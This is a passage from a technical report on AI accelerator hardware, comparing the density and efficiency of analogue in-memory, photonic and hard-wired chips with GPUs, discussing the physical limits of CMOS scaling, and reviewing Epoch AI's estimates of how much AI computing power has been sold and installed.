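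The published density is 1.88 tera-operations per second per mm², or 0.94 tera-MAC/s, but that counts only the memory array and its converters. Dividing by the whole 11.4 mm² die gives 0.12. (The die is a test chip with other circuits on it, so a product would land somewhere in between.)

The speed advantage shrinks in the same way. Nadalini and colleagues modelled a larger version of the chip running one layer of a small language model. The analogue array multiplied by fixed weights about 60 times as fast as the chip's digital processors. But the whole layer ran only 2.5 times as fast when reading a prompt and 3.3 times as fast when generating text, because the rest of the work stayed digital.

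The drop is even larger for a chip called Falcon in their comparison table. Its analogue part reaches 750 tera-operations per joule with one-bit numbers, but the complete system, which also does some 8-bit floating-point work, reaches 16. Compute density falls from 1.9 to 0.075 tera-MAC/s per mm².

The highest published figures are for arrays alone. *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) cites an analogue array with 1,540 tera-operations per joule and about 6 tera-MAC/s per mm². *A 33.6-136.2 TOPS/W Nonlinear Analog Computing-In-Memory Macro for Multi-bit LSTM Accelerator* (2025) cites an all-digital array with 89 tera-operations per joule and about 8 tera-MAC/s per mm². A digital chip in Nadalini and colleagues' table, made on an 18 nm process, reaches 6.8 tera-MAC/s per mm² at 4-bit precision, 2.4 times the B200's density, but it can store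 only about half a million 4-bit weights.

Most of these chips are meant for wearables, sensors and other small devices. d-Matrix builds data-centre accelerators around a similar idea, but Peake's list of architectures with real deployment includes no in-memory designs.

### One model wired into the silicon

An ordinary multiplier has to accept any two numbers, but if the weight can never change, the circuit can be much simpler. Multiplying by five, for example, only requires shifting the input two binary places and adding the original. Short weights also have few possible products for a given input, so a chip can compute each product once and wire it to wherever it is used.

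Taalas, a Canadian start-up, takes this idea furthest. Its first chip contains only Llama 3.1 8B, on 815 mm² of 6 nm silicon. The company reports about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. An H100 holding the same model in four bits could read its weights, once per token, at most about 840 times a second, so the rate Taalas reports is roughly 20 times as high. At one MAC per weight per token, the chip delivers 0.17 tera-MAC/s per mm². That would be unremarkable as a peak rate, but it is a delivered rate, and an H100 serving a single user would deliver less than 0.01.

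For every chip that holds its model on the silicon, the number of weights per square millimetre matters at least as much as MACs:

| Chip | Million weights per mm² | Silicon for 8 billion weights (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Groq, first chip (SRAM) | 0.6 | 12,600 |
| MEGATRON, memory array only | 1.5 | 5,300 |
| Cerebras, third generation (SRAM) | 1.9 | 4,200 |
| Taalas (wired in) | 9.8 | 815 |

The SRAM rows assume four bits per weight. Taalas mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights and acknowledges some loss of quality. At its density, a trillion-parameter model would need about 125 chips of the same size, and none of them could run another model. Taalas says it can turn a new model into hardware in two months. It opened a public demonstration in February 2026 with an 8-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards, and the company has not yet shown that the approach works on a large one.

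### Photonic processors

In the simplest photonic design, one modulator scales the brightness of a light beam by the input and a second scales it by the weight, so the final brightness represents their product. A photodetector adds up the light from many beams, and beams of different wavelengths can share the same path. Optical parts are large compared with transistors, but they can work at tens of billions of steps per second.

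Lam, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic photonic computing with an electro-optic analog memory*, describe the field's potential as peta-MACs per second per mm². The device they measured has four microrings, tiny loops that each filter one wavelength, and stores weights to about five bits. Published densities fall steeply as the authors count more of the machine:

| Device | Tera-MAC/s per mm² | What the figure covers |
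|---|---|---|
| *Photonic systolic array for all-optical matrix-matrix multiplication* (2024) | 6,200 | A theoretical density from simulation |
| *Nanophotonic cavity based synapse for scalable photonic neural networks* (2022) | 770 | One 13 µm² filter at an assumed speed |
| *Microrings as programmable temporal kernels enabling photonic AI beyond 100 Gbaud* | 24 | An 8 × 8 array of rings, without the area of lasers and converters |
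| *On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core* (2026) | 0.24 | A small optical chip, tested in the laboratory |
| Lightmatter's processor | 0.023 | Four complete 128 × 128 cores with their analogue circuits |
| H100, 16-bit / 8-bit | 0.61 / 1.22 | The whole die |

The small optical chip in the fourth row classified flowers from the Iris dataset, a classic beginner's exercise, with 93% accuracy, which fell to 83% at the chip's full rated speed.

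Lightmatter has built the most complete photonic processor for neural networks. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reports that it performs 65.5 trillion operations per second on 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power. It uses a 16-bit format in which blocks of numbers share a scale. Its four cores each measure 14 by 24.96 mm, so the optics cover about 1,400 mm², not counting the separate control chips in the package. By these figures, the H100 has 26 times the processor's compute density and 1.7 times its energy efficiency. Accuracy is less of a problem, since Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, report that the processor kept 97.8% of the 32-bit accuracy on a standard image test without retraining.

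Liu and colleagues work for Lightelligence, whose processor, PACE, has a 64 × 64 array accurate to 7.6 bits. PACE's advantage is low latency. One pass takes three nanoseconds, which suits optimisation problems where each step depends on the last, but at one pass every three nanoseconds it would do only about 2.7 trillion operations per second.

The largest recent claim comes from Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS*. They put 256 × 256 optical multipliers on one chip and report 1,000 to 6,000 trillion operations per second, at 330 trillion operations per joule. The lower total corresponds to 25,600 channels, each running at 20 billion steps per second. They demonstrated 7-bit accuracy on 8 × 8 parallel channels at 120 billion steps per second, or about 15 trillion operations per second in total. The wider array reached 6-bit accuracy.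 They also generated correct text with a half-billion-parameter language model, a much harder test than flower classification.

Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) built a rack-mounted system that runs ordinary trained networks on a 9 × 3 array, described in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*. A single reading has a typical error of 19%, and averaging four readings cuts that to 11%. They estimate its efficiency at 0.022 tera-operations per joule, based on a projected power of 2.5 watts, most of it for converters and amplifiers. They expect efficiency to improve with array size, since an *n* × *n* array does *n*² MACs but needs only about *n* converters. Loading new weights takes 62 milliseconds, mostly because the control electronics are slow.

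Slow reloading of weights is a serious problem for language models. In *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) point out that attention, the part of the model that relates words to one another, multiplies two tables of numbers that both change as the model runs. Some common photonic designs can't update their weights fast enough for that.

Peake's list of architectures with real deployment includes no photonic processors. In *A New Kind of Computer*, Lightmatter presents its photonic processor as research and says the company is now "fully committed" to connecting other companies' chips with light.

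### From a headline figure to a GPU comparison

*A 262 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic AI Accelerator* (2025) projects 262 trillion operations per second at 0.27 picojoules per operation. That speed assumes the accelerator computes 4,096 products (16 × 16 × 16) at once. According to *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores* (Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues, 2026), the experiments used one input modulator and one weight modulator, switched across the paths in turn.

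Morison and colleagues then modelled this type of processor, including its lasers, optical amplifiers, converters and receivers, and searched for the most efficient design at each precision. Analogue hardware uses more power at higher precision. Each extra bit doubles a converter's power in Zhu and colleagues' formula, and a more precise result needs more light to stand out from the noise.

The model leaves out digital memory and control logic. The last photonic row below assumes that they use half of the B200's 0.11 picojoules and that a photonic chip would need the same amount for them.

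| Step | Picojoules per operation | Tera-operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Published projection | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| Best modelled design, 3-bit results | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Best modelled design, 4-bit results | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| The same with memory and control | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| B200, 4-bit | 0.11 | 9.0 |

The B200 is about seven times as efficient as the modelled photonic design. The comparison favours the photonic design, because its *results* are accurate to four bits, whereas a GPU takes 4-bit inputs and adds up their products at higher precision. The modelled design isn't identical to the one in the projection, and better components would improve its efficiency. Morison and colleagues expect the largest gains from lower losses where light enters and leaves the chip and from more efficient amplifiers, and smaller gains from more wavelengths or faster modulators.

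Adding the same 0.055 picojoules per operation lowers the microring chip's efficiency from 26.7 tera-operations per joule, a figure that already includes lasers and converters, to 11. It lowers Zhou and colleagues' figure from 330 to 17. If half of a GPU's energy goes to memory and control, eliminating the energy used for multiplication would only double its efficiency. To do better than that, a photonic chip would also have to move less data.

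Other estimates that include the surrounding electronics are mostly low. Arockiaraj, Wijeratne and colleagues (2026), in *System-Level Performance Modeling of Photonic In-Memory Computing*, calculate 2.5 tera-operations per joule on scientific workloads. *High-clockrate free-space optical in-memory computing* estimates about 3 and projects 500 for a larger array. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) gives upper limits of 0.4 for crossbars and 10 for meshes of interferometers.

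Zhu and colleagues are more optimistic. They simulated a photonic crossbar designed for attention, including its converters, lasers and memory, and found that it would use less energy per 8-bit operation than a B200, with a density closer to the A100's. This is the best evidence that photonics could compete on efficiency, but it comes from a simulation of eight small cores, and NVIDIA has since released Rubin.

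The choice of GPU also affects the comparison. *What is next for LLMs?* concludes that photonic chips already beat electronic ones by orders of magnitude in density and efficiency, but the NVIDIA GPU it uses for comparison performs 0.16 tera-operations per second per mm². The H100 performs 15 times as many at eight-bit precision.

### One trend line or several

Forecasters usually track AI hardware by a few measures, such as FLOP/s, HBM bandwidth and power. These worked well while nearly all accelerators had similar designs, but they can mislead when designs diverge. Groq's chips have no HBM, so they count as zero in a tally of HBM bandwidth. Measured by TPP at its delivered rate, a Taalas chip equals about 0.07 of an H100, even though it serves a single user about 20 times as fast. A forecast that converts megawatts into computing power using NVIDIA's efficiency would be too low if in-memory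 chips did a large share of the work.

One proposed remedy is to model each architecture's scaling separately, based on what limits it. The limit is the density and cost of SRAM for Groq's design, partly TSMC's capacity to make connected wafers for Cerebras, and utilisation for GPUs. Each model would also include changes in chip design, manufacturing and deployment, since any of these can remove a bottleneck. Design may change soonest. Dally says NVIDIA can now adapt its library of basic circuits to a new process overnight on one GPU, a job that used to take eight people about ten months. If designing a chip becomes that much cheaper, specialised chips will be worth making for smaller markets.

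The main objection is that the new designs are still a small part of installed computing power, most of which comes from GPUs, TPUs and their close relatives. Peake counts over a million of Amazon's Trainium chips running Anthropic's models, up to a million TPUs promised to Anthropic, and commitments from OpenAI and Meta for six gigawatts each of AMD's GPUs. All of these are digital matrix engines with HBM, so the usual measures still describe them reasonably well.

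How long that remains true depends on how fast a new architecture grows. Suppose one supplies 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows 3.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated in May. Its share would be 3% in 2027, 9% in 2028 and 25% in 2029. Ignoring it would change a forecast for 2027 only a little, but would change one for 2029 a lot. Tenfold growth every year would be exceptional, and a new chip takes about 18 months to design before a factory can make it in volume.

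Even supporters of separate models expect GPUs to dominate until about 2028, so a single trend based on GPUs and TPUs is good enough for forecasting total computing power until then. Forecasts of fast inference need separate models sooner, because Cerebras's chips are already in commercial service and their speed depends on SRAM. Training forecasts need them less urgently, because the analogue, photonic and hard-wired prototypes have so far shown their results on inference, and a chip with fixed weights can't train the model it contains.

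## How far density and efficiency can still rise

Ordinary digital chips, which use a technology called CMOS, will supply most of the world's AI computing power for at least the next few years. Their density depends on how small transistors and memory cells can get and on how much heat a cooling system can remove from each square millimetre. Their efficiency depends on the energy needed to switch a transistor and to charge a wire.

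### Transistors and memory cells

TSMC's N2 process went into volume production in late 2025. It is the company's first process in which the gate, which switches a transistor on and off, fully surrounds the channel that carries the current. The figures below come mainly from two Tom's Hardware articles, *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips* and *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

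| Node, compared with | Volume production | Power at the same speed | Speed at the same power | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2, N3E | 2025 | −25% to −30% | +10% to 15% | 1.15× |
| N2P, N3E | 2026 | −36% | +18% | 1.15× |
| A16, N2P | 2027 | −15% to −20% | +8% to 10% | 1.07× to 1.10× |
| A14, N2 | 2028 | −25% to −30% | +10% to 15% | 1.2× |
| A13, A14 | 2029 | not given | not given | 1.06× |
| A12, A16 | 2029 | lower | higher | higher |

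The density figures, except A13's, are for a chip that is 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analogue circuits. From N2 to A14, density rises about 6% a year and arithmetic per joule rises 10% to 13% a year. Moore's law, a doubling of transistor counts every two years, would require growth of 41% a year.

TSMC is aiming its A16 and A12 processes at data centres. Both supply power from the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. If A12 improves on A16 as much as A14 does on N2, which Tom's Hardware expects, moving from N3E to A12 would raise density about 1.5-fold and cut power at the same speed by 59% to 64%. Rubin already uses N3P, which is slightly better than N3E, so Rubin's successors would gain a little less. Accelerators will also save less power than these figures imply, because part of their power goes to memory and links between chips, and designers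 usually use some of the saving to run the chip faster.

SRAM is still shrinking more slowly than logic. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), in *ISSCC 2026*, report that logic area fell 40% from N5 to N2, while two types of fast SRAM cell shrank by 18% and 2%. Denser, slower SRAM shrank by about 16%. Lammers gives SRAM density as 32 megabits per mm² for N5 and 38.1 for N2, a 19% gain over two generations. According to Lapedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, TSMC achieved the latest 10% gain by reducing the circuits around the cells.

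If a chip split evenly between logic and dense SRAM moved from N5 to N2, its logic would shrink to 60% of its old area and its SRAM to 84%. The logic would become 1.7 times as dense but the whole chip only 1.4 times, and SRAM would take up 58% of the new area. Designers could keep less memory on the die, but then the MAC units would sit idle more often for lack of data. Better circuits can recover some of the lost density. For example, MediaTek has designed a ten-transistor cell that stores 22% to 63% more per mm² than the standard eight-transistor one.

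### Heat per square millimetre

Making transistors smaller used to make them run cooler automatically. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, traces the explanation to a 1974 paper by Robert Dennard, who pointed out that power per unit area stays constant if voltage shrinks along with the transistor.

The energy of one switch is proportional to *CV*², where *C* is capacitance (the charge stored per volt) and *V* is voltage. If engineers reduce every length and the voltage by a factor of 1.4, capacitance falls 1.4-fold and *V*² falls twofold, so each switch takes 2.8 times less energy. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, and each can switch 1.4 times as often, so that area can perform 2.8 times as many switches per second while producing the same heat. If the lengths shrink but the voltage stays fixed, energy per switch falls only 1.4-fold,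 and the same increase in switching doubles the heat per square millimetre.

Voltage stopped falling as fast as transistors shrank because transistors leak current. At room temperature, lowering the gate voltage by 60 millivolts cuts an ordinary transistor's current at most tenfold, so a chip running at very low voltage can't turn its transistors fully off. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) listed power as the limiting constraint on single-processor performance.

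Compute density is energy efficiency multiplied by watts per square millimetre, so chipmakers can also raise it by designing chips to draw more power per unit area. The 6.6-fold rise in 16-bit density from the A100 to Rubin is the product of a 2.8-fold rise in efficiency and a 2.3-fold rise in power per unit area, from 0.48 to about 1.1 watts per mm² at Rubin's assumed 1,800 watts. Once cooling cannot remove any more heat per mm², density can rise only as fast as efficiency.

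### Wires and the Landauer bound

Shrinking transistors does little to reduce the energy needed to send a signal across a chip. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that on-chip wires have had a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007. At 0.7 volts, charging and discharging one millimetre of wire therefore takes about 0.1 picojoules.

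Their paper lists typical energy costs for modern chips:

| Operation | Picojoules |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | 0.15 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1 to 10 |
| Reading one bit from external memory | 5 |

Moving a 16-bit number across the chip takes about 64 times as much energy as performing an operation on it. Packaging can shorten the distance data travels between chips. Ahmad and colleagues describe a TSMC bridge that transfers data between neighbouring dies using 0.36 picojoules per bit.

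A far lower limit comes from thermodynamics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

**E = kT ln 2**

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 K), the Landauer bound is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. At its dense 4-bit peak, Rubin uses about 0.05 picojoules per operation, enough to erase 18 million bits at that bound.

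No practical CMOS chip could get close to that bound, because a transistor needs extra energy to hold its state reliably against thermal noise, one operation switches many transistors, and wires need charging. Reversible circuits could in principle go below it, because they avoid erasing information and recover most of the energy they use. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) describes conventional CMOS as fast approaching its practical limits and presents reversible circuits as a possible successor.

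### An estimate of the limit for CMOS

Ho and colleagues tried to work out where those limits are. They add two energies for each 4-bit operation, one for switching transistors and one for charging wires:

**E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²**

| Term | Range |
|---|---|
| *Q*, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| *N*, transistors switched, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
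| *C*, wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| *L*, length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| *V*, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

The low end of *N* comes from a bare 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at any step. The high end includes control circuits and other overhead. *Q* ranges from 10 to 350 times the Landauer bound. The model omits leakage, which Ho and colleagues expect to be negligible in most cases.

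Ho and colleagues drew many random values from these ranges and got a central estimate for the limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction. If energy grows with the square of the number of bits, the 16-bit limit is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. They summarise the remaining room for improvement as 50- to 1,000-fold.

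(The published range for wires alone, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, fits the formula only with *V* in place of *V*². Squaring the voltage gives 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The midpoints of all the ranges, with *V*², give a total of about 9 × 10¹⁵, so the central estimate is still plausible.)

Efficiency could rise about 130-fold from Rubin's level at 1,800 watts in 16-bit arithmetic, and 240-fold in 4-bit, before reaching the central estimate of the limit. The 4-bit factor is larger because switching from 16-bit to 4-bit makes Rubin only 8.75 times as efficient, whereas the square rule allows a factor of 16. If 16-bit efficiency kept growing 12% a year, as it has on NVIDIA's chips since 2022, it would reach the central estimate in about 43 years. At 40% a year it would take 14 years, or 10 if the true limit is five times lower. The limit therefore hardly matters for a forecast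 that ends in 2031.

Progress could stall long before then, because the central estimate assumes improvements that the industry has not been making. Wire capacitance has been flat since 2007, and a 2022 industry roadmap projected no reduction for another 15 years and a drop in supply voltage to only 0.6 volts. With today's capacitance, a supply of 0.6 volts, the longest wires in the range and 300 switches per operation, the formula gives 2.4 × 10¹⁴ 4-bit operations per joule, only 12 times Rubin's figure.

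The estimate also counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. At the central limit, one 4-bit operation would take about 0.0002 picojoules, but reading a 4-bit number from external memory takes 20 picojoules today. Unless memory improves, a chip would have to use each fetched number more than 90,000 times before arithmetic took as much energy as reading from memory. Whole accelerators will probably stop improving well below the limit for their arithmetic.

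### A projected ceiling for GPU performance

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu projected a limit on speed instead. Their model, in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They considered 21 features of each chip and kept two, the number of cores and the process size, which is the node name read as a length in nanometres:

**log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)**

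They then extended the historical trends in both features until each reached a limit. Process size stops shrinking somewhere around 0.7 to 3 nm, because a transistor can't be much smaller than an atom. Core count stops rising when each core has too few transistors to work well, a limit they based on the 600,000 transistors per core that was the lowest found in past GPUs. In the median projection, process size reaches its limit in 2030 and core count in 2033. Performance levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 tera-FLOP/s.

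That ceiling is for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic without Tensor Cores. Comparing it with Rubin's 35,000 tera-FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic would make the model look absurd, but the two figures measure different things. In the right format, recent chips have only just reached the predicted band:

| Chip | Year | Ordinary 32-bit peak (tera-FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X | 2021 | 48 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 67 |
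| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 163 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 157 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 130 |

In the model, the performance of top GPUs doubles every 2.7 years. Starting from the H100, that would mean about 145 tera-FLOP/s in 2025 and 188 in 2026. Based on figures from AMD and NVIDIA, AMD's latest chip is slightly ahead of this trend and NVIDIA's is well behind.

Both companies reached this performance by using more silicon, while the model assumes that GPUs stay roughly the same size. The MI355X has eight compute dies. Lockwood notes that Rubin has two full-sized ones. Each delivers 65 tera-FLOP/s, slightly less than the H100's single die. NVIDIA's performance per die in this format has therefore already levelled off, earlier than predicted and below the predicted band.

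The flat 32-bit numbers reflect a design choice, though, so they are weak evidence for a physical limit. Rubin does less than half as much ordinary 32-bit arithmetic per transistor as the H100 because NVIDIA used the extra transistors for low-precision formats. AMD's 32-bit rate also fell by 4% from the MI300X to the MI355X while its low-precision rates rose. The model can't predict the AI performance of chips whose makers no longer try to improve 32-bit performance.

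Two of the model's inputs, core count and process size, have also lost their meaning. Given the MI355X's 16,384 cores and 3 nm process, the formula predicts 56 tera-FLOP/s, about a third of the real figure, because each core now does two MACs per clock cycle. Process size is now just a label. The model's limit on it has a median of 1.5 nm, which TSMC will pass in name with A14 in 2028, but gates on leading-edge chips are still 10 to 20 nm long, according to Koch and Patel (2025), in *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory*. Transistor density may well stall around 2030, but for reasons other than transistors reaching the size of an atom.

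### Stacked dies

The model does not cover chips built in three dimensions, which manufacturers are now pursuing. TSMC (2026) plans to offer A14 dies stacked on A14 dies in 2029. It is also enlarging its flat packages. A version due in 2028 will hold about ten large compute dies, compared with two in Rubin, and 20 HBM stacks.

Stacking dies does not get more arithmetic out of a wafer. Two stacked H100 dies would do 1.22 tera-MAC/s per mm² of package area in 16-bit arithmetic, twice the density of one die. But they would use 1,628 mm² of silicon, so density per mm² of silicon would still be 0.61 tera-MAC/s. A forecast that starts from wafer output must leave stacking out of its density trend to avoid counting the same silicon twice.

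Two stacked dies would produce 1,400 watts over the area of one, about 1.7 watts per mm², and heat from the lower die would have to pass through the upper one. If the cooling system could handle only 700 watts, each die would have to run at half power. Based on NVIDIA's figures for the H100 PCIe, each might then deliver 65% of its full performance, so the pair would do 1.3 times the work of one die at full power. That is reasonable for a buyer short of electricity or rack space, but a poor use of silicon if it is scarce.

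The main benefit of stacking is shorter wires. Ahmad and colleagues report that when Intel bonded two dies with 56 tiles each, connecting the tiles vertically as well as sideways raised data throughput by almost 40%. The vertical connections had a negligible effect on the energy of each transfer. Koch and Patel report that Meta cut both delay and energy by 40% by putting SRAM on top of the processor in a design for virtual-reality headsets. Stacked chips are still expensive to make, and in early 2025 the only major product with memory bonded onto logic in this way was a line of AMD processors.

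Stacking transistors on a single wafer does raise density per mm² of silicon. In a complementary FET (CFET), the two transistor types of a CMOS circuit sit one above the other instead of side by side, which fits about 1.5 times as much circuitry into the same area. TSMC has built a working logic gate this way. To make a whole chip, it would have to build the upper transistors without damaging the lower ones and reliably connect billions of these pairs.

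### The case for much more headroom

Epoch AI also cites a more optimistic estimate by the essayist Veedrac, who wrote in 2021 that transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold. The industry's roadmap at the time implied about a billion transistors per mm² by 2028, 20 times the density of GPUs in 2021. Stacking layers of logic could raise density further. Veedrac imagined a block 30 mm square and 4 mm thick with 100 layers of logic, and pointed out that flash memory already had 144 layers. Even that block would use two billion atoms per transistor, so the number of atoms would not limit its density.

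The roadmap's target now looks out of reach. NVIDIA's Rubin has 336 billion transistors, or at most 210 million per mm² of its compute dies. A 1.5-fold gain by the A12 process would bring that to about 315 million in 2029. In a review four years after the essay, Veedrac acknowledged a stark lack of progress in transistor density and said the essay should have recognised how serious the SRAM problem would become. By then, one of the roadmap's main targets, wires 8 nm wide, had slipped from 2028 to 2033. Veedrac was unsure whether the delay meant that shrinking had reached a limit or that engineers had found easier gains elsewhere, such as backside power. Veedrac also considered it too early to judge 3D stacking.

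Some evidence since 2021 supports the claim that people declare limits too early. Many engineers expected silicon transistors with gates shorter than about 10 nm to leak too much to be useful. Koch and Patel report that Intel has since made one with a 6 nm gate that switches almost as sharply as theory allows. But this was a single laboratory device, and a product needs billions of transistors.

The optimistic and pessimistic estimates differ mostly in their assumptions about what engineers can change. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assume flat chips with a minimum number of transistors per core. Veedrac allows many layers and new kinds of memory, and relies on cooling channels inside the chip to remove the heat. Ho and colleagues don't limit the number of layers, but they assume circuits lose the energy of every switch as heat, so in their model extra layers add computing power only by using more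 electricity.

The comparison with flash memory is weakest on heat, because most flash cells are idle at any moment while an accelerator's MAC units are supposed to work constantly. A hundred layers of H100 silicon in Veedrac's block would draw about 77 kilowatts. Even if Rubin's successors became ten times as efficient as the H100, a block with the same computing power would still have to shed nearly 8 kilowatts from an area slightly larger than one H100 die. Flash makers also build their layers together on one wafer, whereas stacking 100 separate dies of 900 mm² would take 90,000 mm² of silicon, more than a whole 300 mm wafer, for one chip.

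## How much computing power has been built

Most chip companies don't publish how many accelerators they sell, so researchers infer the number from other evidence. The most detailed public estimate is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset covering NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together supply the large majority of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI converts sales of each chip model into H100-equivalents by multiplying the number sold by the ratio of the chip's dense 8-bit rate to an H100's. A million TPU v7 chips therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

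### From revenue to chips

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates NVIDIA's and AMD's chip sales by dividing revenue by price. NVIDIA publishes its revenue from computing hardware every quarter, and its managers say on earnings calls roughly how sales split between chip generations. The paper divides each model's share of the revenue by a price based on press and analyst reports. It uses ranges for the prices and shares, draws many random values from them, and reports the median result with a 90% interval. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold about 422,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2023, with an interval of 356,000 to 501,000.

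NVIDIA's statements provide a partial check. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Josh You and colleagues at Epoch AI added up Hopper revenue from NVIDIA's accounts and got $126 billion. That would pay for 5 million chips at $25,000 or 4.2 million at $30,000. They favour the lower count because Huang is unlikely to have rounded 5 million down to 4 million. The check is no longer independent, though. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, correcting a coding error would have pushed Hopper sales above NVIDIA's figure, so the researchers raised their assumed prices, which left the total almost unchanged.

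Google buys TPUs through Broadcom, which handles their physical design and orders them from TSMC. Broadcom took in about $20 billion for AI chips and networking in its 2025 fiscal year, about 65% of it for custom accelerators. You et al. attribute roughly $12 billion of that to Google. To estimate the price of a TPU, they add up the costs of the die, memory, packaging and assembly, then add Broadcom's margin. A TPU v7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 ($5,000 ÷ 0.4) at a 60% gross margin, close to their median estimate of $12,000.

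The assumed mix of chip models can affect an estimate of total computing power as much as the revenue does. At the estimated prices, a billion dollars buys 370,000 TPU v5e chips, with the computing power of 74,000 H100s, or 244,000 of the newer v6e chips, with the computing power of 226,000 H100s. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions, mainly about how fast Google switches production from one generation to the next. The revision raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and of their combined computing power by 36%.

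The count of Amazon's chips is the least certain. The original estimate started from the roughly 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in two data-centre campuses that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic. You et al. assumed that these were about half of all Trainium2s. After Amazon disclosed volumes, Epoch AI cut the total from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. This removed some 740,000 H100-equivalents, about 5% of the world total it had published two months earlier.

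Most of the 90% intervals in the dataset span about a factor of two, but the Trainium2 revision shows that an estimate can move by nearly that much when a company releases one new figure. The dataset also leaves out gaming cards, smaller chip designers and NVIDIA's lower-grade L40, and it doesn't subtract retired chips. Retirements probably matter little so far, because if sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old make up only about 6% of everything sold.

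### Chips sold and chips running

A delivered chip can't be used until its owner installs it in a building with enough power and cooling. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) allows four months between sale and use in its estimate for one Huawei site. If the same delay applied everywhere and the total computing power sold grew 2.6-fold a year, about 27% of that total would not yet be running, because a fast-growing total always includes many recent sales.

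Satellite images provide a separate estimate of how much computing power is running. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI found 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation at the sites it tracks on 31 March 2026, which is 26% of its world total of 20.2 million. Most of the other 74% is probably in data centres that Epoch AI doesn't track, so it isn't necessarily idle.

Power figures need a similar correction. Epoch AI calculates them by multiplying the number of chips by their rated power, but estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much.

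### Growth of the stock and growth of additions

By January 2026, the chips in Epoch AI's dataset added up to more than 15 million H100-equivalents and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The chips and the rest of the equipment in their data centres would together need about 20 gigawatts. Epoch AI reported that capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and that NVIDIA's chips supplied over 60% of that capacity. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for the growth rate.

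In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months instead of every seven. It had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s.

The two findings are consistent. The January headline was about total capacity, but Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, says the researchers fitted the trend to quarterly sales, so both rates measure growth in sales. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth multiplies sales by 37.5, an average of 3.3-fold a year, which matches the January rate. That rate therefore includes a surge that had already ended. Extending it for three years would multiply sales by 36, whereas extending the later rate would multiply them by 16.

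When annual additions to the stock of computing power grow at a constant rate for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate. When growth in additions slows, growth in the stock slows only gradually, because the stock at the start of the slowdown is still small compared with the new additions. The table shows this with a simple model in which additions grow sixfold every year until 2023 and 2.5-fold every year afterwards, with additions in 2023 set to 1.

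| Year | Added during the year | Growth of additions | Stock at year end | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0 | 6× | 1.2 | 6× |
| 2024 | 2.5 | 2.5× | 3.7 | 3.1× |
| 2025 | 6.3 | 2.5× | 10.0 | 2.7× |
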